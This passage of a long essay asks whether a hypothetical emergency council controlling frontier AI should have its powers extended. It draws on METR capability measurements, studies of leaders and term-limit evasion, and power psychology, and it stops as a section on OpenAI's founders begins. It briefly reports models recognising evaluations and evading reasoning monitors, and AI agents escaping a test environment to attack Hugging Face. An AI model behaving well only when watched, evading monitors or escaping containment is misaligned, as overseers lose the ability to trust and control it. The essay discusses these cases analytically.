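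Unlike Stalin's doctrine, some claims about danger could be refuted in principle, but they are much harder to test than an ordinary forecast. Bostrom's proposal for constant surveillance came from one such claim, his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which compares new inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that statistics can't settle whether the urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. Only emptying the urn could refute the hypothesis, and nobody will ever do that, so it is a poor foundation for powers that are meant to be temporary. The paper also argues that Bostrom's remedy, a much stronger global government, would probably increase existential risk overall.

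Claims about AI can be much more specific than that. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described the idea of an overthrow by May as an outlier. Anyone will be able to check in the summer of 2027 whether the disaster happened. His forecast can be tested, but not quickly, because a quiet spring would not prove him wrong. If he meant a 10% chance, someone who had been evenly divided between his view and the view that there was no such danger should still give his view a 47% probability after a quiet spring.

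The hardest case at present is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading people who monitor its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he concludes that "similar scores indicate we are losing ground".

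He may well be right, but his reasoning is uncomfortably close to that about the saboteur who does good work, since the model's good behaviour no longer counts for much in its favour. The difference is that researchers can measure evaluation awareness, which could fall, and can try to build tests that a model can't distinguish from real work. If such tests found no problems year after year and the council still gave them no weight, its suspicion, like Stalin's, would no longer depend on evidence.

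### The evidence from 2026

Much of the useful evidence about AI comes from events far short of catastrophe. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

This incident is strong evidence that the hazard is real, because AI agents got out of an environment that was meant to contain them and attacked an outside organisation. It provides much less evidence about the chance of an existential catastrophe, and almost none about the risk gap. OpenAI had plenty of experts, so if anything the incident should make people a little less sure that a council of experts would do better than a ministry.

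Near misses, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to count. If escapes fell from twenty a year to two, people would notice the improvement in far less than 300 years. But the council would probably do the counting. Closer monitoring also finds more escapes, so the recorded number might rise while the systems were becoming safer.

Tests of what models can do might offer another way to show that the danger has passed, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever it tries to do. The best-known measure is the *time horizon* in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length, measured by how long the experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements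 above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR can set an upper limit on a model's abilities only if the model fails some tasks. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had solved some of the hardest ones, which left METR with little evidence of what the model couldn't do. METR's best guess was 12 hours, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. Certifying that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper limit, which these tests have trouble providing.

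The results also depend on how people analyse them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time of horizons hardly changed under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. People seem to know AI's rate of improvement better than its capability, and a council would need to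 know its capability to say that the danger had passed.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the warning about 16 hours applies to the older set of tasks. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

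Some evidence also suggests that the standard tests overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and, after an upward adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on the usual benchmarks were more than 30 times as long. This is a serious objection to forecasts that AI will soon run its own research. It is less reassuring about accidents and attacks, because a single success may be enough to cause harm even if the system usually fails.

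Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not show how the model would use them. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its September evaluation. It looked mainly at whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Safety research may eventually fill this gap, for instance by finding ways to inspect a model's goals directly, and a council that wanted to give up emergency control would have good reason to fund that research.

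Outsiders would still need to see the results. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Rodriguez points out that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next.

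Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. A council in charge of all frontier AI would have at least as good a reason for secrecy, since the details that showed how dangerous a system was might also help someone build one. The public would then have to take the council's word at each renewal on whether the danger had passed.

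## The belief that nobody else can be trusted with the task

Even if AI is still dangerous when a renewal comes up, the ministry might handle the danger as well as the council does. The second premise of the argument for an extension is that it would not, and holders of emergency power find this easiest to believe when they think only they can do the job.

### What the belief claims

An *indispensability belief* is a holder's belief that nobody else could do the job safely. It is a judgment about other people as well as oneself, though it can sound like an accurate opinion of one's own skill. A surgeon who says she has the lowest death rate in her hospital is making a claim her colleagues can check, and another surgeon could still become as good. If she says nobody else should ever operate, she is also judging surgeons she has never met and students she has never taught.

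At a renewal, the council only has to show that the ministry would do worse over the next two years. That may well be true of a ministry with a dozen experts, but that doesn't mean nobody could do better or that the ministry couldn't learn.

People also cling to power for reasons unrelated to whether anyone else could do the job. Some enjoy it, and others fear prosecution or obscurity once they leave. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would persuade the person to go. A council member who sincerely thought herself indispensable would be relieved to meet an equally able successor, while an ambitious one would be annoyed. One who feared prosecution might want legal protection. On the day Boris Yeltsin resigned as president of Russia in 1999, his successor, Vladimir Putin, signed a decree giving Yeltsin immunity from prosecution.

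Motives are usually mixed, and people are poor judges of their own. Someone who loves running the council will find it easy to believe that the world needs her there.

### When it matters who is in charge

Economists have tried to measure how much difference a national leader makes. Comparing growth under one leader and the next can mislead, because a bad economy may have brought down the first. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the economy has little influence on when such deaths happen. From a list of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 deaths they could use.

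Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they needed to know how large a change to expect by chance. If a country's yearly growth has a variance of σ² and leaders make no difference, the change between two five-year averages has a variance of about 2σ²/5. Around the 57 deaths, the variance of this change was 31% higher than expected. If successive leaders are no more alike than leaders picked at random, this implies that a leader one standard deviation above the average, or better than about 84% of leaders, adds 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. As a check, they repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual.

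The effect came mainly from autocracies, where a one standard deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. It was especially strong where an autocrat had no political parties or no legislature to restrain him. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, although they might have missed a small one.

A council that controlled all frontier AI would probably have few restraints, so the quality of its members could matter enormously, perhaps more than the quality of whoever runs a ministry that answers to parliament and the courts. The growth result suggests that strong institutions reduce the need for exceptional people, though growth is only a rough guide to safety.

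The council could not cite the study as evidence that it should stay, because a leader can matter a great deal without being better than his successor. Growth rose or fell sharply in many countries after a leader died, but these changes roughly cancelled out, leaving an average change of only −0.1 percentage points. If the typical leader had been irreplaceable, average growth should have fallen further. In Mozambique, it rose from −7.7% a year under Samora Machel to 2.4% after his death. Jones and Olken also found that a leader's time in office did not predict how growth would change after his death, which suggests that long experience had not made leaders harder to replace.

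A particular leader could still be exceptional. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, as it does in their model, and the present leader is one standard deviation above the average. He would outperform 84% of successors chosen at random. But if there were ten candidates, there would be an 82% chance that at least one was better than him.

Finding that candidate is hard. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual national leaders had contributed to growth, and found that few had made a statistically significant difference. It also points out that knowing leaders matter in general tells people little about any particular one. The people choosing the council's successor could therefore choose badly, but the council can't be confident that it is the exception either, because quiet years are even weaker evidence of skill than growth figures.

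### Presidents who decide to stay

Presidents often try to stay in office past their term limits. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at 234 presidential terms due to end in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018. They counted 60 attempts to evade the limit, and two-thirds succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Most of these attempts were by leaders who first came to power through democratic elections.

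None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty of the attempts involved amending it, and 60% of those succeeded. Six relied on courts to reinterpret the limit, and five of those succeeded. In five countries the president introduced a new constitution and claimed that his years under the old one didn't count, and in three he delayed elections. All eight attempts worked. The remaining six presidents tried to install a successor they could control, but only two succeeded.

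Of these methods, delaying an election on the grounds that the country is too unstable to hold one most resembles extending emergency control. It worked in all three cases, but that is too few to prove much. The wider pattern is more informative, because it suggests that someone who wanted to keep emergency control would probably find a lawful way. A council could ask parliament for another two years, or a new statute could restart the time limit.

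The holder might not be satisfied with one extension either. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had the constitution amended so that he could serve a second term from 2006, and then tried for a third. The Constitutional Court stopped him in 2010. Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that had successfully blocked a president's attempt to stay past a term limit, and courts helped in 30% of the cases where the president stayed. Most failed attempts collapsed because of popular resistance. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but hadn't tried because he knew it would never succeed.

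These figures cover what presidents did and don't measure how many of them thought themselves indispensable, but their own explanations are some help. Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 and wrote around then that Africa's problem was leaders who overstayed. Thirty years later, campaigning for another term, he said it was the wrong time for him to go. He described himself as an old man who had saved the country, and asked how he could leave a banana plantation he had planted just as it was starting to bear fruit. By then parliament had abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2017 it abolished the age limit that would have stopped him from running again.

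In his explanation, Museveni claims to have rescued Uganda and comes close to claiming that he owns it. The explanation also gives him a reason to stay whatever happens. If the plantation is doing well, he should be there for the harvest, and if it is doing badly, it needs the man who planted it. The speech doesn't show whether he believed this or merely found it useful.

Michael Bloomberg made a more modest case in New York in 2008. He asked the city council to let him run for a third term as mayor, arguing that the financial crisis called for his experience. He had made a fortune in finance, so his claim of skill was plausible, but it was not evidence that nobody else in a city of eight million could do the job. The council voted 29 to 22 to change the term limit, Bloomberg won a third term, and voters restored the old limit in 2010.

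Defenders of term limits have to accept that the limits will sometimes remove a good leader. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes term limits as a commitment voters make in advance to give up the option of keeping a popular executive. The commitment would be pointless if an incumbent could cancel it by being popular, or by persuading people that he was the best person available.

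### Power and the illusion of control

Having power may encourage people to overrate what they can do with it. The psychologist Nathanael Fast and his colleagues tested this in *Illusory Control* (2009). In their first experiment, 38 students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, a time when somebody had power over them, or something unrelated to power. Each student could then win money by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it or let the experimenter do so.

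Everyone who had written about having power chose to roll the die, compared with 69% of the neutral group and 58% of those who had written about being powerless, although the choice did not affect the odds. In another experiment, people in the role of manager felt more control over outcomes than people in the role of subordinate, although neither group could influence them. This feeling helped explain why the managers were also more optimistic.

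A council might make the same mistake about years without a catastrophe. Its members would remember the training runs they had refused and the late nights before a difficult vote, so they could easily think that they had kept the world safe. They might sometimes be right, whereas a person throwing a die has no control over the result.

But the experiments are weak evidence. The first had only about a dozen students in each group, so a few different choices would have changed its result considerably. Psychologists have also come to doubt whether asking people to remember having power makes them feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. In the first two, the usual exercises did not significantly change people's sense of power. FORRT's *From Power to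 Inaction*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a different power experiment, which failed.

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defended the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They argued that its effects depend on how easily people can recall an episode of power, which might explain why some replications fail. Adam Galinsky, a co-author, had also worked on the die experiment. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means the effect is more fragile than it first looked.

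None of these later studies repeated the die experiment itself, so it remains an interesting small result. Even if it held up, remembering power for an hour is very different from holding it for ten years. Psychology hasn't proved that council members are deluded, but it is fair to tell them that feeling in control is poor evidence that they are in control.

### How the belief makes itself true

A holder of emergency power who falsely believes that nobody else could do the job can make that belief true by acting on it, for example by choosing weak deputies. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why a ruler who fears betrayal might prefer less competent advisers.

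In a simplified example with invented numbers, conspirators regularly ask the ruler's chief adviser to join them. No plot can succeed without him, and three in ten would succeed with his help. He would gain as much from joining a successful plot as he would lose from joining a failed one. A dull adviser can't tell which plots would succeed, so he stays loyal because any plot he joined would probably fail. A clever adviser can tell, so he waits for one that would succeed and joins it. The ruler is therefore safer with a dull adviser, even though a dull adviser governs worse.

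Egorov and Sonin expected weak and vulnerable rulers especially to make this choice. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them called their work a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Members of an AI council would have less reason than a sultan to fear murder. They might still fear a deputy who could leave to start a rival company, or who understood the work well enough to tell parliament that the council was no longer needed. If they promoted only people who shared their view of the danger, they could honestly report after ten years that none of their deputies was ready to take over.

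Jones and Olken open their paper with a remark by Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who ruled Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 until he died in 1993: "There is no number two, three, or four." After his death, his prime minister and the speaker of parliament competed to succeed him. The speaker won, the army overthrew him in 1999, and civil war followed in 2002. A president who allows no number two leaves his country badly prepared for his death, though the turmoil had many other causes, including a long economic decline.

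Secrecy can have the same effect without any fear of betrayal. When Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, Harry Truman had been vice-president for almost three months and knew next to nothing about the atomic bomb. He got his first full briefing 13 days after becoming president. The day before Roosevelt died, his officials could rightly have said that Truman was unqualified to make decisions about the bomb, but he was unqualified only because nobody had told him about it.

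If the council kept its evidence about dangerous AI secret, the ministry couldn't learn to judge a risky training run. The best of the ministry's dozen experts might also leave for the council, where they could work on more interesting decisions. By the next renewal, the council would be stronger and the ministry weaker without anyone having done anything improper.

In the earlier example, the ministry's improvement shrank the risk gap by a fifth each year, and the extension rule justified nine one-year extensions. If secrecy and the loss of staff slowed that to a twentieth each year, the rule would justify 35. The rule attributes the gap to the ministry, although the council may have caused much of it. A holder of emergency power can therefore strengthen its case for staying by neglecting its successor.

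### What Anthropic's leaders have said

Anthropic is only loosely comparable to the council, because it has competitors and governments can regulate it. Its leaders have still had to say publicly who they would give up their technology to, and on what terms.

In September 2026 the CBS journalist Jo Ling Kent asked Dario Amodei if he would give up control to the government. He said he would, "to the right combination of governments". When she pressed him, he said a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He was not sure about handing over the company, but he thought democratically elected governments might exercise some kind of oversight or joint governance, which would take years to arrange. Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, reproduced the exchange.

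Amodei's worry about abuse applies to his own company too, and he did not claim that only Anthropic could be trusted, so his position isn't a belief that nobody else can be trusted with the task. Obsolete concluded that he would apparently not fully submit to any government or combination of governments in any situation. That goes further than his answer, which left the question open.

The newsletter makes a better point about timing. Amodei has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, but he expects joint governance to take years. If he is right about both, the technology will arrive before there is anybody he thinks fit to take charge of it. It would also matter who decided which combination of governments was the right one. If the company decided, it could sincerely accept the idea of a handover and still reject every candidate.

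Obsolete also quotes a February podcast interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave. He added that he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. They will probably be just as slow in ten years, so a company that waited for them to speed up might wait indefinitely.

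In the same month, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A sensible argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses while a careless one continues, the pause may only give the careless company the lead. The argument depends on how bad the competitors are, so a company can accept it without thinking it has any unique talent. But it also makes the company's own place at the front look like a safety measure, and every company that considers itself the careful one can use it.

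By September, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed common limits on the pace of progress for companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. If that worked, it would matter less whether Anthropic was in front. Amodei also committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This would give outsiders some knowledge of how a frontier company works, but not the power to run or stop anything.

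### What has the holder done to make itself replaceable?

A holder of emergency powers who says nobody else can do the job is sometimes right. Around 2000 the United States began refurbishing some of its nuclear warheads and found it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material inside them. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everybody who understood it had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Much of what an emergency council learned about dangerous AI would probably also be hard to write down, and a ministry that took over too early might have to rediscover it during an accident.

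The same story is also a reason to prepare successors early, since council members retire and die too. A council that sincerely feared what would happen without it should be more anxious than anyone to train replacements. At each renewal, outsiders could therefore ask what the holder of emergency powers has done since the last renewal to make itself replaceable. They could answer this without settling how dangerous AI is or whether the holder's fear is sincere.

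For the imaginary council, the best evidence would be a good record from the ministry's own trials with medium-sized models. An independent examiner could also give the ministry a simulated emergency, such as a model escaping from a test, and compare its response with the council's. Sending some of its ablest staff to work at the ministry would count in the council's favour, but a training programme that kept being postponed would not. Hiring the ministry's best people would count against the council.

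The answer should carry little weight at the first renewal, because two years may be too short to build a competent ministry. By the fifth, a council that still had no plausible successor would have failed at an important part of its job. That wouldn't make an immediate handover safe, since the public would suffer from the ministry's mistakes. But parliament could replace the council's members, or make a further extension depend on the ministry taking over particular decisions by set dates.

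The council could object that training more people spreads dangerous knowledge. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason not to train a few dozen officials who have passed the same security checks as the council's own staff. Training them would also take experts away from urgent work, which is a real problem in a crisis but less convincing as an excuse after ten years.

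A holder could pass this test by grooming a successor who would keep taking its instructions, as six of the presidents tried to do. Examiners would need to see the ministry refuse the council something it badly wanted, and see the refusal stand.

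## Why holders of power see rivals and successors as dangerous

A council can defend the second premise without praising itself, by arguing that the people waiting to take over are reckless or malicious. Sometimes it will be right. But holding power may also make other people look worse than they are, so the council could come to distrust a ministry that had done nothing to deserve it.

Suppose the council refuses to hand over control because the ministry's director once hid a laboratory accident from parliament. Anyone can check whether she did, and if she didn't, the council will need another reason. But if the council distrusted the ministry from its first day in office and would distrust any director, the distrust more likely comes from the council's own position of power, though the two kinds of distrust probably feel the same to its members.

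### What power does to trust

Psychologists can test whether power itself changes people's opinion of others by giving it to some people at random. Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues (2015), in *Why leaders punish*, told 98 Dutch students that they would play a game with strangers for small sums of money. Some students learned that they were managers with full control over the common pot, and the rest heard nothing about power. The managers trusted the other players 0.6 points less on a seven-point scale. The typical manager was more suspicious than about 72% of the students without power, although neither group knew anything about the strangers.

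This was one of nine studies. In another, an online survey of 165 people, those who felt powerful in daily life were slightly less trusting. In a third, people who had written about a time they held power expected more tax evasion than people who had written about being powerless. That result relies on the same recall exercise as the die experiment, so it deserves the same caution.

Power holders also wanted punishment to serve a different purpose. A European survey from 1981 asked people what the main aim of prison should be. Among those who did not choose re-educating the prisoner, about 62% of managers and 46% of other workers wanted prison to deter others or protect the public, rather than punish offenders for what they had done. Managers also differ from other workers in education and income, so the survey can't show that power caused the difference. In an experiment with 94 students,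 however, those randomly chosen to be managers again cared more about deterrence. When the researchers told everybody that players in such games usually can't be trusted, the students without power came to think much as the managers already did, though the evidence for this effect was borderline.

Someone who punishes to deter is thinking about what people might do next. A council with this outlook might shut the ministry out because it expected future offences, even if the ministry's record was clean.

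A ministry that tries to win the council over with favours could make the council trust it less. Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky ran five studies for *How power corrupts relationships* (2012). In the first three, people with power were more likely to think that a favour was done to get something in return. They were also less grateful, less inclined to return the favour and less trusting. According to Kellogg School of Management's *Life in the spotlight can be lonely*, people trusted a subordinate less than an equal after receiving a favour from them, but ordinary exchanges at work had no such effect. In the fourth study, people who earned more than their spouses were more cynical about their spouses' kindness and less committed to the marriage.

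Some of this cynicism is probably justified, because a subordinate usually has more to gain from pleasing a boss than an equal does. These studies don't establish how much suspicion is too much. However, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggests that powerful people may accept kindness as genuine because their high self-esteem makes it easy to believe they deserve it.

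Less powerful people may make the opposite mistake. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015), in *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, varied how much people depended on a partner, and found in four studies that the weaker party trusted more. Their explanation, which Bownds (2015) reproduced in *Low-power people are more trusting in social exchange*, is that people who depend on somebody believe he is kind because they hope he is. If that is right, the public might trust the council too much while the council trusts the ministry too little.

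In *Relative power and interpersonal trust*, however, du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues call earlier findings on power and trust mixed. They suggest that unequal power lowers trust because it creates a conflict of interest, and that the strong and the weak may experience such relationships similarly. If so, the ministry might be as suspicious as the council.

### Leaders who could lose their position

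How much leaders distrust others seems to depend largely on whether they expect to keep their position. *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust* (Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments and a field study in which people in unstable positions of power trusted others less because they worried about losing that power. Leaders who felt secure were less suspicious, according to Rice Business' *Unstable leaders mistrust coworkers*.

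Insecure leaders may also act on their suspicion. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments in which participants led small groups and could reward or penalise the members. Some leaders knew their role was safe, while others heard that roles might change depending on everyone's performance. A comparison group had no leader.

The leaders then faced choices between helping the group and protecting their own position. In one experiment, they assigned roles for a puzzle, knowing that one member was especially good at it. Insecure leaders who said they enjoyed having authority over people tended to make that member the timekeeper, a role with almost no influence on the result. In another, these leaders sent the skilled member away and kept someone inept. In a third, they kept most of the best clues to themselves, though the clues would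 have helped everyone.

*Dominance and Prestige*, a research review by Maner and Case, describes four experiments in which leaders could keep subordinates apart (Case and Maner, 2014). Insecure leaders who liked authority restricted a talented member's messages to the rest of the group but let less able members communicate freely. They put the talented member alone in a room, although they had heard that the group would do better face to face. They also chose a way of working that left no time for making friends, and paired the talented member with someone who was supposed to have a clashing personality.

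Most leaders in Maner and Mead's experiments served the group. Those who mainly wanted respect and admiration tended to give the skilled member an important role even when they risked losing their own. Leaders who loved authority also served the group when their position was safe, and the selfish choices disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group. A council worried about a foreign competitor might therefore share more with its own ministry. It could also learn that talking about the competitor helps keep everyone loyal.

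Regular renewal votes are meant to make the holder's position insecure, but this research suggests that insecurity makes some leaders behave worse. A council has more reason to withhold its best evidence from the ministry when a vote is near. Permanent appointments might make members more willing to share evidence, but would also remove the vote. It may be possible to keep the council's authority temporary while making its members secure as individuals, for example by guaranteeing them good jobs after they leave.

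### How far the laboratory results carry

Students who manage an imaginary business for half an hour are poor substitutes for presidents, because they have no enemies or intelligence briefings and can lose only a few euros. They also know that a psychologist is watching, and may guess what the psychologist hopes to see. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020) notes that the usual ways of making people feel powerful raise concerns about these guesses, which researchers call *demand effects*.

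Studies of real managers are somewhat more convincing. In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) surveyed leaders of organisations and their subordinates in two field studies. Leaders who feared losing power behaved more selfishly, especially in competitive organisations. A survey can't prove that the fear came first, since selfish managers may have good reason to worry about their jobs. But a scenario experiment by the same team produced a similar result. However, an earlier critical review, *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015), concluded that nobody fully understands how power affects decisions within organisations.

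Heads of government and company founders also differ from volunteers because they have competed for their positions. If suspicious people won these competitions more often, leaders would be distrustful even if power had not changed them. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) found that cynical people wanted power more than others did but were no more successful at getting it. This is weak evidence against that explanation, at least for ordinary organisations.

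The experiments studied students, since researchers can't assign presidencies at random. Real leaders might be less biased than students because they have advisers and experience, or more biased because they have much more to lose. They also face opponents who are actually plotting against them. The experiments justify asking a holder of emergency control for evidence about its successors, but they don't show how much to discount its claims.

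### Breaking the rules first

Two rivals can both prefer an agreement and still break it because each expects the other to cheat. Suppose the council and the ministry have agreed not to secretly copy each other's files. If both keep the agreement, each gains 10 units. A side that copies first is sure of 6, and a side that keeps the agreement while the other breaks it gets nothing. Once either side thinks the chance that the other will cheat is above 40%, copying first has the higher expected value.

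In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023), Alia Braley and colleagues surveyed 1,973 Americans and found that Democrats and Republicans were more willing to break democratic rules the more they thought the other party's supporters would do so. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, the researchers told some participants that their opponents were more committed to democracy than they had thought. Those participants became more committed to democratic rules themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

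James Druckman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with several hundred American state legislators, who hold more power than individual voters. The legislators supported undemocratic practices less than the public did, but they overestimated how much the other party's voters supported such practices. Legislators who received the correct figures supported these practices less themselves.

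Both studies measured survey answers, and a legislator who gives a better answer may still vote for a gerrymandered map a few months later. Accurate information also reduces suspicion only if the suspicion is exaggerated. If the ministry really were planning to steal the files, accurate information would make the council more suspicious.

Still, the legislators were real officials, and learning a few facts about their opponents changed their answers. A council and a ministry could each ask an outside body to survey the other's staff confidentially about which rules they would be willing to break. The surveys might show that most people on both sides would rather keep the agreement. Without them, the council might act first, and the ministry's angry reaction would then look like evidence that the council had been right.

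### When a small chance of recklessness is enough

High stakes can lead holders of power to exclude people who are almost certainly safe. Suppose 1,000 people could take over from a ruling council, and 2% of them are reckless. The council's screen catches 95% of the reckless candidates but also wrongly flags 10% of the others.

The screen flags 19 of the 20 reckless candidates. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 19 of the 117 people it flags, about 16%, are reckless. An official who remembered only that the screen was "95% accurate" might overlook how rare reckless candidates are and think that nearly everyone it flagged was reckless.

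A council that did the arithmetic correctly might still reject all 117 people in the flagged group. Suppose a sound successor brings 1 unit of benefit and a reckless one causes a loss of 1,000. Appointing one of them would then bring about 162 units of expected harm and less than 1 unit of expected benefit.

By the same calculation, the council would also reject the 883 candidates who passed, one of whom is reckless. Choosing among them at random brings an expected benefit of just under 1 unit and an expected loss of 1.13. A screen that caught 99% of reckless candidates would cut the expected loss to 0.23, and the council would then accept those who passed. But if the possible loss were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, it would reject everyone again. A holder of power who assumes a large enough loss will therefore reject every candidate under any realistic screen.

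This calculation wrongly treats the council's own risk as zero. If the nine members came from the same population and nobody had screened them, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 17%, about the same as for a single flagged candidate. If all nine had passed the screen, the chance would still be 1%. The danger also depends on whether anyone can stop a reckless person. As with the risk gap, the council has to make a comparison, here between the other eight members' ability to stop a reckless colleague and the ability of others to stop a reckless successor.

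Rejecting everyone also damages the succession, because the sound candidates find other careers and the council is left with the people it already knows. Galinsky told Henretty (2012), in *The curse of celebrity status*, that powerful people tend to retreat into the relationships they had before they gained power, and gave the example of the basketball star LeBron James, whose advisers were friends from high school. Old friends may be excellent, but they have often been chosen only because they are friends.

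### Carlsmith's argument about slightly different values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* examines a more radical reason for distrust. It starts from the common worry that a superintelligent AI might have values close to human ones but slightly wrong, and might be powerful enough to remake the world according to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, has long argued that human values are fragile, in that leaving out even one important part could make the future nearly worthless.

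Small differences in values can matter this much because they grow when somebody pursues a goal to the extreme. Someone who cares most about happiness and someone who cares most about achievement might agree on almost everything in ordinary life, since both want good schools and fewer wars. With unlimited power, the first might fill the world with contented people who never attempt anything difficult, and the second might fill it with exhausted geniuses. Each could see the other's world as a terrible waste.

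In "An Even Deeper Atheism," Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ slightly from one another's, and might still differ after long reflection. If a slight difference in values is enough reason to fear an AI with great power, it seems to be a reason to fear other people with the same power. The "atheism" is a lack of faith that things will turn out well by themselves. Yudkowsky applies it to nature and to intelligence, and Carlsmith asks why it should not also apply to human values.

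One reply to the argument that even small differences can make a rival or successor dangerous is that people have similar bodies and share an evolutionary history and much of their culture, so they differ from each other far less than they might differ from an AI. This is plausible, but it fully answers the argument only if human differences are small enough to be harmless, and nobody knows how small that is.

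Another reply is that people's values would converge if they knew more and thought for longer. They might, but philosophers have thought about ethics for more than two thousand years without agreeing. Even a holder of power who expected convergence would have to guess which values people would end up with.

A successor could be safe without sharing all the holder's values, because many people value other people's freedom to live in ways they would not choose themselves. For example, a successor who loves achievement might still leave plenty of room for contented idleness if she also cared about tolerance. Tolerance is therefore an important quality in a successor, though it is easy to fake.

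The argument also depends on somebody having enough power to push the world to an extreme. If several institutions can block each other, people with different values have to bargain, and slight differences lead to ordinary political quarrels. Carlsmith's argument gives the council no reason to prefer itself, because to the ministry, the council is also a group of people with slightly different values and enormous power. The argument is a reason to divide that power, whoever has it now.

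### The letters between OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders had this quarrel in 2017, and their emails became public through the lawsuit Elon Musk brought against the company in 2024. The emails record what the founders told each other at the time, but they are not a neutral history, because both sides chose what to emphasise and money was at stake as well as safety.

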